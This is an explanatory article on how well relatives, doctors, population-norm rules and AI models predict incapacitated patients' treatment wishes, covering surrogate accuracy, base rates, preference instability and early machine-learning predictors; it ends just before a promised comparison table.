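# How well AI systems infer an individual patient's preferences, and when they fall back on population norms

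## What is being predicted, and how well do people predict it?

Patient preference prediction means trying to work out which treatment a person would choose when they cannot say or have not yet decided. Relatives and doctors do this every day, usually with only their own judgment, and researchers now test AI systems at the same task. It matters most for preference-sensitive decisions, which are medical choices where the best option depends on what the patient values. Whether to treat pneumonia with antibiotics is hardly ever such a decision for a healthy 30-year-old, but it often is for someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease, because some people would want the infection cured and others would rather let it take its course.

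*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a hard case of this kind. S is 26 when her heart stops, and by the time a crew restarts it, lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but without any sign of awareness, and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. Someone has to decide whether to continue the feeding or stop it and let her die. S left no advance directive, a document recording what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

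Other patients can speak for themselves but still need help. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, BMJ, 2012) describes Susan, who is 78, has heart failure and has just learned that she has breast cancer. She dreads surgery but accepts her doctor's advice to have it. Afterwards, she bitterly regrets the operation when a friend who also had breast cancer says she chose hormone therapy because something else would probably kill her first. Suppose Susan had asked an AI chat system instead. Such systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The model would have her age, her diagnoses and whatever else she thought to type. To advise her well, it would also need some idea of how much she fears the operation and how much she values a few extra years of life.

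In both cases someone or something has to work out what this one person wants. We can still ask Susan, although her first answer may not settle the matter. Mulley and colleagues use the term "preference diagnosis" for a doctor's inference of what a patient would choose if fully informed. They have good reason to specify "fully informed". In an American study they cite, nearly 90% of patients having an elective procedure to open narrowed heart arteries believed it would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. Information changes choices, too. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid cut the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgical treatment from 75% to 58%. So a tool that perfectly predicted what uninformed patients say would still be predicting the wrong thing.

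### The surrogate's task

A surrogate is a person, usually a relative, who decides for a patient who cannot. Surrogates are often needed. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that in American intensive care units, at least 70% of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. Many Western countries have roughly the same rules for surrogates, applied in the same order. If there is an advance directive, the surrogate follows it. If there isn't, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate decides based on the patient's best interests only when little is known about the patient's preferences.

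Under substituted judgment, S's husband is supposed to predict what she would choose, not say what he wants for her or, strictly, what he thinks would be good for her. Researchers can therefore measure surrogates' accuracy by asking the patient and the surrogate the same question while the patient can still answer, then comparing their answers.

### The human benchmark

The standard figure comes from a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who restate it in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The review pooled 16 studies, with 151 hypothetical scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned a treatment needed to save or sustain life. In a typical scenario, the patient has had a major stroke, has been in a coma on a breathing machine for months and will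 probably not wake up. Patients said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped, and surrogates separately guessed the patients' answers.

Surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. Here and below, accuracy means the share of predictions that match the patient's own answer. It does not measure how well an answer about an imagined coma reflects what the patient would want in a real one. The two most popular remedies did not improve accuracy. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better than pairs who had not. Several of the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues cite found physicians even less accurate than surrogates.

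Earp and colleagues call surrogates, who are right 68% of the time, only slightly better than chance. That seems harsh if chance means a coin toss, but any accuracy figure should be compared with the base rate, the share of a population that wants a given treatment. Where nearly everyone wants the same thing, a guess will usually be right even if the guesser knows nothing about the patient.

One question in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical stroke decisions, was whether the patient would want tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment. Of 200 patients, 195 wanted the drug. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly in 192 cases (96%), but predicting that every patient wanted the drug would have been correct in 195 (97.5%). Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

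Cohen's kappa is a statistic that strips out this free agreement. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance given how often each side says yes, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Five refusers are too few to prove much about surrogates in general. Still, the same pairs had a kappa of −0.02 on whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial. A reader couldn't tell this from their overall accuracy across the four stroke questions, which was 76.5%.

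The choice of scenarios affects the benchmark for the same reason. Surrogates scored 78.4% on the subset of scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues chose for testing a population-based predictor, ten points above the pooled figure. They suspect these scenarios were easier because they involved the patient's current health or familiar things such as coma and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

Later work on dementia found about the same accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, most of them on how well surrogates predict. Median accuracy was 71%, and about half the studies fell between 64% and 75%. The lowest and highest results, 33% and 100%, both came from one trial with 14 pairs. The surrogates who got everything right had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia, while the others had only heard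 a description.

Clayton and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than the 2006 review about whether talking helps. Five of the articles they reviewed found that advance planning or discussion improved accuracy. In one, a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. But a much larger study, with 2,750 pairs, found that discussion made surrogates more certain but no more accurate. The safest interpretation is probably that a detailed conversation can help, while a signed form or a vague conversation years ago mostly does not.

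### What partners think they know

Surrogates' 68% accuracy would be less worrying if they knew when they were guessing. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, tested whether they do with 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners took part in the same survey. Respondents rated, on a four-point scale, how important 11 aspects of the end of life were to their partner, and answered three questions about the medical treatment their partner would want. The partners answered for themselves.

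Most people were confident that they knew their partner's wishes: 83% said they knew their general end-of-life wishes "rather well" or "very well", and 82% said the same about medical treatment. Their knowledge was less consistent. The share of exactly right answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the item. On average, people got 5.1 of the 11 importance ratings exactly right, or 8.6 when they only had to distinguish "important" from "not important". They averaged 1.9 out of 3 on the medical questions. Over a quarter (27.3%) were wrong about whether their partner would want CPR in their current health, and 41.8% could not tell whether choosing the place of death mattered to their partner.

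Spouses were most accurate when predicting whether their partner would forgo all life-prolonging measures if incapacitated with little prospect of recovery, with 81.3% answering correctly. But 94.6% of respondents would forgo such measures themselves. As with the stroke drug, someone who always gave the common answer would have been more accurate than the spouses, some of whom chose "I have no idea". Spouses did worse on CPR, where opinion was divided (63.3% wanted it) and a correct prediction depended more on knowing the person.

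Confidence was a real but weak signal of accuracy. Out of three questions, people who said they knew their partner's medical wishes "very well" got about half a question more right than those who said they knew them poorly. This difference may not hold in other populations. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of pairs agreed on goals of care, and agreement had little to do with how confident the surrogate felt. The Swiss figures may also overstate the couples' accuracy, since some could have filled in the questionnaire together.

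### Surrogates' own values

When people don't know what someone else wants, they can substitute what they would want themselves. The newest evidence on this is a survey experiment that Lauren Hersch Nicholas of the University of Colorado and her co-authors published in JAMA Network Open in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), nearly 6,000 participants each read two vignettes about an unconscious 85-year-old in hospital with a sudden, severe illness, one with dementia and one without, and said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. They endorsed it for 39.8% of patients with normal cognition and 21.5% of patients with dementia. Participants who would want such treatment for themselves recommended it more often.

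Written instructions influenced participants' recommendations but did not determine them. *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, the university's own account, written by Pieters, reports that with no advance directive, participants recommended treatment for 15.6% of patients with dementia and 38.9% of the others. When a directive explicitly requested treatment, the figures rose to 41.0% and 66.3%. Most participants therefore still advised against life-sustaining care for a patient with dementia who had requested it in writing.

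Neither account reports how large the effect of people's own wishes was, but an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers does. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,445 American adults using similar vignettes and also asked what they would want for themselves. The table shows the share who chose life-extending treatment for a patient with dementia.

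| Respondent's own wish | Patient's wishes unknown | Directive asks for comfort care | Directive asks for life extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort care only | 11% | 5% | 66% |
| Life extension only if it restores health | 17% | 7% | 69% |
| Life extension in any case | 51% | 16% | 84% |

When the patient's wishes were unknown, one kind of respondent was nearly five times as likely as another to choose life-extending treatment for the same imaginary patient. A directive narrowed the gap but did not close it. Experience did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Only 47% of respondents who mentioned their own experience of dementia or end-of-life decisions followed a dementia patient's request for life extension, compared with 74% of the rest. Similarly, in the 1998 study in the review by Clayton and colleagues, surrogates with experience of life-sustaining treatments had markedly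 lower odds of predicting correctly.

These experiments probably overstate how much a real spouse projects. The respondents had never met the patient, so they had little besides their own values to go on, and it was reasonable to use them. They were also asked what the surrogate should do, which is not quite the same as what the patient would want. Real surrogates mix the two questions as well. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Some of the 32% of predictions that surrogates get wrong may therefore come from relatives who had a fair idea of what the patient would say but chose something kinder.

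### What doctors think patients want

The best-known evidence that doctors misjudge patients' preferences, despite seeing many patients face the same choice, is in the BMJ article by Mulley and colleagues. Doctors estimated that keeping the breast was a top priority for 71% of people with breast cancer, but only 7% of patients said it was. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would put living as long as possible among their top priorities, but only 59% did. The article also cites a study of dementia in which patients valued continued life with severe cognitive decline substantially less than doctors supposed. Members of the public made the opposite error in the vignette experiments, withholding treatment that patients with dementia had asked for.

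The breast cancer figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients in general report, so they don't measure how well a doctor predicts a particular woman's answer. The evidence for that kind of error is the finding from Shalowitz and colleagues that physicians predict patients' preferences less accurately than surrogates do. In their longer report for the King's Fund, a British health charity, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, credit both pairs of breast cancer figures to Lee, Dominik and colleagues (2010), in *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions*. Mulley co-authored that paper, which aimed to build and validate questionnaires, not to test doctors' judgment. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which the orders in hospital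 records matched patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time, though that may reflect poor record-keeping as much as poor judgment.

The doctors in the BMJ figures therefore got the base rate wrong. Better data could fix that, and Mulley and colleagues want health systems to collect it so that doctors can start from what patients with the same illness report. They add that doctors should not assume a given patient is the average one. A surgeon who relied on the 7% figure would be right about most women with breast cancer but would misjudge those for whom keeping their breast comes first.

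## How can anyone tell whether a prediction was right?

Nobody can ask S whether her husband guessed correctly, so researchers test AI models the way they test surrogates, by having them predict what people who can still answer say they would want in a hypothetical situation. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), for example, scores its models against what each of 1,811 Swiss survey participants said about wanting resuscitation, and compares the models with the participants' own partners.

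The test compares prediction methods fairly, since they all get the same questions and scoring. But the people whose preferences are being predicted are only imagining the coma or the cardiac arrest.

### Why there is no better test

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give four reasons why nobody can properly confirm a prediction about an incapacitated patient. The patient may have left no record of what they wanted. They cannot tell us now. Nobody can check afterwards if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, or if the patient never regains capacity. Even a patient who recovers may give a different answer than they would have before, because a serious illness can change what people care about. Earp and colleagues add that in extreme cases we might doubt whether the recovered patient is still the same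 person.

Checking predictions by following up survivors relies on a skewed sample. *Ars Technica*'s *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reports on Ahmad, a Seattle researcher who plans to test AI surrogates on hospital data and can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Most survivors received the treatment in question and recovered well enough to talk, so they are likely to approve of it. Patients who died after doctors withheld treatment, or who were left with severe brain damage after receiving it, cannot report that they would have chosen differently. A model that always predicted "treat" could therefore score very well on such a test.

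Earp and colleagues point out that surrogates and doctors face the same difficulty, so it isn't an objection to AI in particular. They recommend comparing the available methods with one another on hypothetical scenarios, and adding stronger evidence where possible. Researchers could predict people's wishes from earlier data and compare the predictions with what those people say shortly before they lose capacity. If some of them recover, the researchers could ask again. This would bring the test closer to the real situation and show how much people's answers change through an illness, though it still would not show what S wanted.

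### The target moves

Even a competent patient's answer may change. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had asked the same people about end-of-life care more than once. Of these, 24 had enough data to calculate how many people or preferences stayed the same. In 17 of the 24 (71%), more than 70% of preferences were stable.

In Auriemma and colleagues' review, 70% was a threshold that most of the studies passed, not an average. They gave no average because the studies differed too much in their questions, the time between measurements and their definitions of "stable". *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) misquotes the result as an indication that only 70% of patients' preferences are stable.

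Hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally changed their answers less over time than older adults without serious illness, and refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. This is mildly reassuring, because predictions would matter most for the sicker patients. Tests that use general population surveys are more of a concern, because those surveys rely heavily on healthier people, whose answers seem to be the least stable.

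A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found much more change. It covered 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of them at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. But Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed at least once, and some studies asked as many as seven times. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

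Part of this rise may occur simply because patients were asked more times. If each later answer has an independent 80% chance of matching the first, 20% of patients will have changed their answer after one repeat. After four repeats, only 41% (0.8⁴) will have given the same answer every time, so 59% will count as unstable, even though the chance of a different answer was the same at each repeat.

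Chance probably doesn't explain all of the changes in patients' preferences. Individual studies in the review linked changes to depression, hopelessness, a recent hospital stay and a poor understanding of the prognosis. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive care.

In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six things at the start of the study, after 12 weeks and after 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings to each of five of them, including comfort and independence, but only 61% did so for extending life, which matters most in a decision about life support. The percentage of the group who considered extending life important fell only from 43% at the start to 39% at the end, so comparing just those two figures would miss most of the individual changes.

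### The accuracy ceiling

People don't always give the same answer when asked again, which limits how well a predictor can score. Suppose people repeat their first answer 80% of the time, and a predictor gets every first answer right. It would score only 80% against their second answers, because people changed the other 20%.

Researchers can allow for this by calculating normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of answers predicted correctly / share of answers the person repeats

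A score of 1 means that the predictor matches a person's answers as often as the person does when asked again.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured normalised accuracy on non-medical questions in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and answered it again two weeks later. They repeated 79.5% of their answers. A language model given each person's interview and other survey answers correctly predicted 72.8% of the answers the researchers had held back. Its normalised accuracy was therefore 72.8 / 79.5, or about 0.92.

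Dividing by consistency makes the model's score look nearly perfect, but it also raises the scores of predictors that use no information about the individual. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone scored 59.3%, or 0.75 after normalising. The model closed about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and the 79.5% consistency rate, which is a better measure of its performance.

Readers can also mistake a normalised score for a raw one. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a brief on the first version of the study, reports that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Earp and colleagues cite the same work as showing an accuracy of about 85%. If people repeat roughly 80% of their answers, the simulations predicted about 68% of answers correctly.

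Measured accuracy also depends on which round of answers researchers score against. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the second round of answers, the model's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. The accuracy of a version given only basic demographics barely changed, from 60.4% to 60.3%. So some of the advantage of the model given more information probably came from matching how people happened to answer the first time.

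Two weeks may also be too short a gap. For 108 of 131 questions, participants' two-week consistency was higher than the reliability that other researchers had estimated from surveys two years apart. Park and colleagues suspect that some people remembered their earlier answers. If so, the true ceiling is lower than 79.5%.

Normalised accuracy divides a predictor's accuracy by the rate at which patients repeat their own answers, but there is no agreed rate for treatment preferences. The surrogates' 68% accuracy would become a normalised accuracy of 0.85 if patients repeated 80% of their answers, but 0.97 if they repeated only 70%, which would make the surrogates look almost as good as the patients themselves. A normalised score for a medical predictor therefore means little unless the researchers asked the same patients the same questions twice.

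### Wishes that rest on wrong facts

A patient can also give the same answer every time and still misunderstand what they are choosing. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. They asked how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after CPR outside a hospital. In Switzerland the real figure is below 8%. Only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct band, 0–25%, which includes estimates three times too high. 65.2% said they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped.

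People who chose the correct band for the chance of survival were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR than those who didn't, after adjusting for age, education, health and other characteristics. Those who put the chance above 50% were 22 to 23 points less likely to refuse than those who chose the correct band.

This does not prove that the false belief caused the wish, since people who very much want to live may also be more hopeful about CPR. The question also didn't mention alternatives such as comfort care, and Meier and colleagues suspect that some people chose CPR because they thought the only alternative was abandonment. The Swiss prediction models learned from answers to the same long-running survey of ageing, so even when a model correctly predicts that someone wants CPR, that wish may rest on a misunderstanding.

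A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that a better conversation changes patients' answers. *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions* (Becker, Gross and colleagues, 2025) assigned 206 junior doctors in six Swiss teaching hospitals to one of two ways of asking newly admitted patients about resuscitation. Both groups attended a one-hour communication workshop. The intervention group learned about shared decision-making and the outcomes of CPR, practised with a simulated patient, and received feedback on at least three real conversations. These doctors also had a checklist and a decision aid, which showed a patient receiving CPR, a patient on a ventilator and a graph of realistic outcomes. After cardiac arrest in hospital, fewer than 20% of patients survive to discharge, and about 40% of the survivors have substantial neurological problems.

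The trial included 2,663 patients and excluded those with cognitive impairment or almost no chance of a good recovery. In the intervention group, 50.0% chose not to have resuscitation, compared with 37.2% under usual care. After adjustment, patients in the intervention group were 1.37 times as likely to make this choice (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.50). They also knew more about resuscitation, scoring 4.0 out of 6 compared with 3.2, and were less uncertain about their decision, scoring 14.4 compared with 21.8 on a 100-point scale of decisional conflict.

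Which doctor a patient met was random, so the gap of nearly 13 points means that at least one patient in eight would have chosen differently after the other kind of conversation. A model that perfectly predicted choices under usual care would be wrong about at least that share of patients on a ward with the trained doctors.

It is less clear what changed their minds, because Becker and colleagues did not collect detailed data on what doctors and patients said. They therefore cannot separate the effect of the survival figures from that of the pictures, the checklist or the extra attention. Patients in both groups felt very little pressure, though those in the intervention group felt slightly more (0.7 against 0.4 out of 10). The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*, an independent appraisal of the trial, adds that the researchers interviewed patients within 24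 hours and that patients might have answered differently with more time to reflect.

### Does the preference exist before the question?

One way to make sense of these findings is that each patient has a stable preference and any single answer is a noisy measurement of it. Mood, wording and false beliefs all push the answer away from what the patient really wants. If that is right, 80% is not a hard ceiling. Take a yes-or-no question, and suppose that patients report their real preference with probability q and make their mistakes independently each time. Two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

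q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80, so q ≈ 0.89

A predictor that knew the patient's real preference would match 89% of answers, more than the patient's own earlier answer would, so its normalised accuracy would be 1.11. Researchers who accept that such a preference exists should inform people properly, ask them several times and score predictions against the combined answers.

The other possibility is that people partly form the preference when someone asks. Many healthy adults have never thought seriously about spending months on a ventilator, so they work out an answer on the spot, using whatever they can take from the question and the person asking it. If they repeat that answer two weeks later, it may show only that they remember it. Before they were asked, the only thing a predictor could have gotten right may have been their tendency to answer one way in certain circumstances.

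The trial by Becker and colleagues fits both views. The doctors may have corrected a mistake and let patients say what they had wanted all along, which would explain why the patients were less uncertain. Or the graph and pictures may have helped create a new preference. The difference between the groups remained after 30 days (48.0% against 36.7%), but the researchers took those figures from medical records, where an instruction stays until someone changes it.

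Murali and colleagues found that people's broad goals changed about as often as their specific preferences, which is evidence against the view that goals are stable and only treatment choices change with the facts. How settled a preference is probably varies with the patient and the question. A seriously ill person's refusal of treatment seems more settled than a frail person's view, soon after an acute illness, of how much it matters to live longer.

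If S had a settled preference about artificial feeding, her husband and parents disagree about a fact, and one side is right even if nobody can ever find out which. If she had never thought about it, there may be no such fact, and her family or a model could at most work out what she would probably have said if someone had explained the situation to her well.

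## How far can data about similar patients go?

The simplest prediction for S uses no information about her. Her doctors could find out what most people would want in a persistent vegetative state and assume she would want the same. On average, this method has matched families' predictions.

In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. Surrogates chosen by the patients predicted their answers no more accurately than the researchers did by assuming that every patient would give the most common answer. Neither an advance directive nor a discussion of the choices made the surrogates more accurate.

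Much of the same team also surveyed patients and surrogates three times over two years. Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) found in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time* that the majority answers from the start of the study predicted patients' wishes better than surrogates did, even when the surrogates made fresh predictions. But the majority view changed over the two years. Four of the 27 items in the first model no longer qualified by the end, five new ones did, and every change was towards refusing treatment. Some of this may be due to the patients getting older, but it means a population norm can go out of date.

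### The 1% rule

A list of majority answers covers only the situations people have been asked about. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a single rule that also covers new ones. They started from opinion surveys, including one in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many Americans would want life-saving treatment for even a 1% chance of a state of health they found acceptable. The resulting rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that it will leave them able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise.

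Shalowitz and colleagues tested the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates. The rule predicted 78.5% of patients' answers correctly, and the surrogates 78.4%.

The rule makes the same prediction for every patient in a scenario, so its 78.5% accuracy depends heavily on how much patients agreed with one another. It is wrong about every minority-preference patient, meaning one who disagrees with the majority of similar patients the rule was built on. Surrogates can identify some of these patients, as one did in the study of the stroke drug. But surrogates were no more accurate overall, so their correct predictions for these patients must have been offset by about as many errors about patients who agreed with the majority.

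Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a looser version of the rule than the one they stated. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so they had the rule predict refusal whenever the outlook was described in negative terms. In one scenario, the patient was "unlikely" to come out of a coma. That could easily mean a 5% or 10% chance, and at those odds a strict 1% rule might predict that the patient wants treatment. So the result supports the idea that most people refuse treatment when the outlook is bad, but it provides little evidence about whether 1% is the right threshold.

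### From the average person to similar people

The rule ignores everything about the patient except the prognosis. Shalowitz and colleagues expected later versions to do better by using the patient's characteristics. They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A doctor would enter these details into a computer, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate how likely he is to want antibiotics.

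In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) turned this into a detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor (PPP), a statistical tool that predicts a patient's wishes from those of similar people. It would need a representative survey of 110 to 130 questions. About 80 would ask about the respondent, including their age, education, religion, mood, attitudes to death and contact with people who cannot decide for themselves. Six would ask about general goals, such as whether to prolong life even if its quality suffers. The rest would ask about treatment in 10 to 20 scenarios.

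Most questionnaires name an illness and a treatment, such as gallbladder surgery for someone with Alzheimer's disease, but leave out how the treatment is likely to turn out. Rid and Wendler would specify how impaired the patient is, how burdensome the treatment would be, what outcomes are possible, and how likely each outcome is and how long it would last. These features can be combined in millions of ways, so their survey would have to focus on the most common and most difficult cases.

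A statistical model would then estimate how each characteristic shifts people's answers. Suppose a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The PPP would estimate how likely someone like her is to want treatment. Critics object that a prediction from group data does not respect her as an individual, but we should first know whether the prediction would be accurate.

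In 2014, nobody knew how far data about similar patients could go. Rid and Wendler had evidence that the average person's preferences predict a patient's wishes about as well as surrogates do. It came from work by Smucker, Houts and their colleagues and from the 2007 test, which used 47 scenarios. They hypothesized that adding personal characteristics would improve the predictions, citing research from other fields in which statistical formulas matched expert judgment 40% of the time and beat it the other 60%. On the radio programme Science Update, Wendler suggested that more data could raise accuracy from about 70% to 90%.

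Rid and Wendler also saw two practical problems. First, people who avoid thinking about death may decline to take the survey, and they are also the least likely to leave an advance directive, so the data would be sparsest for the patients who need the tool. Second, relatives have to describe a patient who cannot answer questions. They will get age and sex right, but a religious daughter may overestimate how religious her father is.

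### How much do characteristics add?

Early evidence was discouraging. *Advance directives for medical care*, a 1991 study, found that age, self-rated health and other demographic features could not usefully predict which treatments a person would want. Outpatients' choices varied with the situation. They refused life-sustaining treatment in 57% of their responses about a coma with some chance of recovery, 79% for dementia, 85% for a persistent vegetative state and 87% for dementia with a terminal illness.

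Newer data show larger differences between groups, at least for CPR. In *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of 1,430 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. Of these, 58.6% wanted CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. With other characteristics held constant, women were 11.2 percentage points less likely than men to want it. People aged 75 and over were 20.4 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64, and people from the Italian-speaking region were 24.8 points more likely than those from the German-speaking region.

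Differences like these improve a yes-or-no prediction only if the majority in some group disagrees with the overall majority. Adding up the effects of age and sex suggests that roughly 76% of men aged 58 to 64 want CPR, compared with about 44% of women aged 75 and over. In a population split evenly between these two groups, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 60% of the time, while predicting "yes" for the men and "no" for the women would be right 66% of the time. Most people fall between these two groups, so age and sex alone would normally improve accuracy by less than six percentage points.

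On another question in the same survey, data about similar patients would probably not improve predictions. Respondents imagined being incapacitated after an accident, a stroke or a heart attack, with very little chance of regaining their mental capacity, and 92.2% would forgo measures that only prolonged their life. The largest group difference was again regional, with Italian speakers 17.7 points more likely to want every appropriate treatment, but about three-quarters of them would still refuse it. A model could therefore learn all these differences correctly and still predict the majority's answer for every patient.

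The prediction also depends on who counts as similar. *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations* reports that 54.6% of the Swiss professionals surveyed would not want to be resuscitated, perhaps because they know how rarely CPR succeeds. For a 65-year-old man who used to work on a resuscitation team, the two groups give opposite predictions, since most older Swiss adults want CPR and most of his former colleagues do not. Using only data from people who share both characteristics could resolve the conflict, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people to learn from. Vilpert and colleagues had only 48 Italian speakers in their sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the regional difference in wanting CPR runs from 15 to 34 points.

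### The first machine-learning predictor

Researchers first built a PPP with machine learning in 2025. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* describes three models, trained on the Swiss survey of ageing, that predict whether a person would want CPR. The first used only demographic data. The second used information likely to be in a hospital's electronic records, and the third added richer information about the person's own preferences.

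The researchers used fivefold cross-validation. They split the participants into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once, so that no model was scored on people it had learned from. The highest mean accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and all three models predicted better than the participants' own partners.

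The demographic model beat the partners too, even though people know their partner's age and sex. But they don't know how people of that age and sex usually answer, and they may also be misled by what they would want themselves. The model's lead over partners may not be large, however. In the separate survey of Swiss couples, 27.3% of respondents were wrong about their partner's wishes on CPR, so up to 72.7% could have been right, which would put them slightly ahead of the best model. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) describes the result a little more cautiously, saying the AI did as well as relatives or better.

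Earp and colleagues cite the 70.6% as promising early evidence for their proposed personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language-model tool that would predict a patient's wishes from that patient's own data. They repeat the researchers' comparison with the usual estimate of surrogates' accuracy, 68%, but that estimate comes from other questions, on which opinion may be more or less divided than it is on CPR. A better comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of predicting the most common choice for everyone.

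Two published figures from the same Swiss survey suggest what that baseline might be. Meier and colleagues found that 65.2% wanted resuscitation, while Vilpert and colleagues put it at 58.6%. The respondents were largely the same people, but Meier and colleagues weighted the answers to represent the Swiss population aged 58 and over, and Vilpert and colleagues apparently did not. Neither sample is identical to the 1,811 people in the machine-learning study, so their split could be somewhat different. On these figures, the best model was about 5 to 12 percentage points more accurate than always predicting "yes". The gain is probably closer to 12 points if the researchers scored their models on unweighted answers.

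That is a real improvement, but it is still far below Wendler's 90%. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a race to build ever more personalised predictors, based on the hypothesis that more detailed data and AI methods will get closer to what patients want. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect evidence on which data help. It reviews 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate outcomes such as their pain, mobility or satisfaction after an operation or other medical event.

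Many of these studies measured discrimination, which for a PPP would mean how well it distinguishes patients who want a treatment from those who don't. The usual measure is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models averaged 0.78. Where researchers checked which information mattered most, patients' own earlier ratings ranked first or second. Age and sex ranked lower, and ethnicity and social background were almost never in the top five.

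Balch and colleagues treat predicting how patients will feel about an operation afterwards as much the same task as predicting their preferences. That seems hasty, because someone can be satisfied with an operation they would not have chosen, or regret one they asked for. Still, if what patients said about themselves beforehand was more useful than their demographics even for this task, adding more demographic detail to a patient preference predictor (PPP) is unlikely to raise its accuracy to 90%.

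### The same score can mean different things

Suppose 65 of 100 patients want resuscitation and 35 do not. The majority rule predicts "yes" for all of them, so it is 65% accurate but wrong about all 35 who would refuse.

Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight. It is the average of the share of wanters predicted correctly and the share of refusers predicted correctly:

balanced accuracy = (65/65 + 0/35) / 2 = 50%

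Tossing a coin for each patient would have the same balanced accuracy on average. The table compares the majority rule with two invented predictors that are about as accurate as the best Swiss model.

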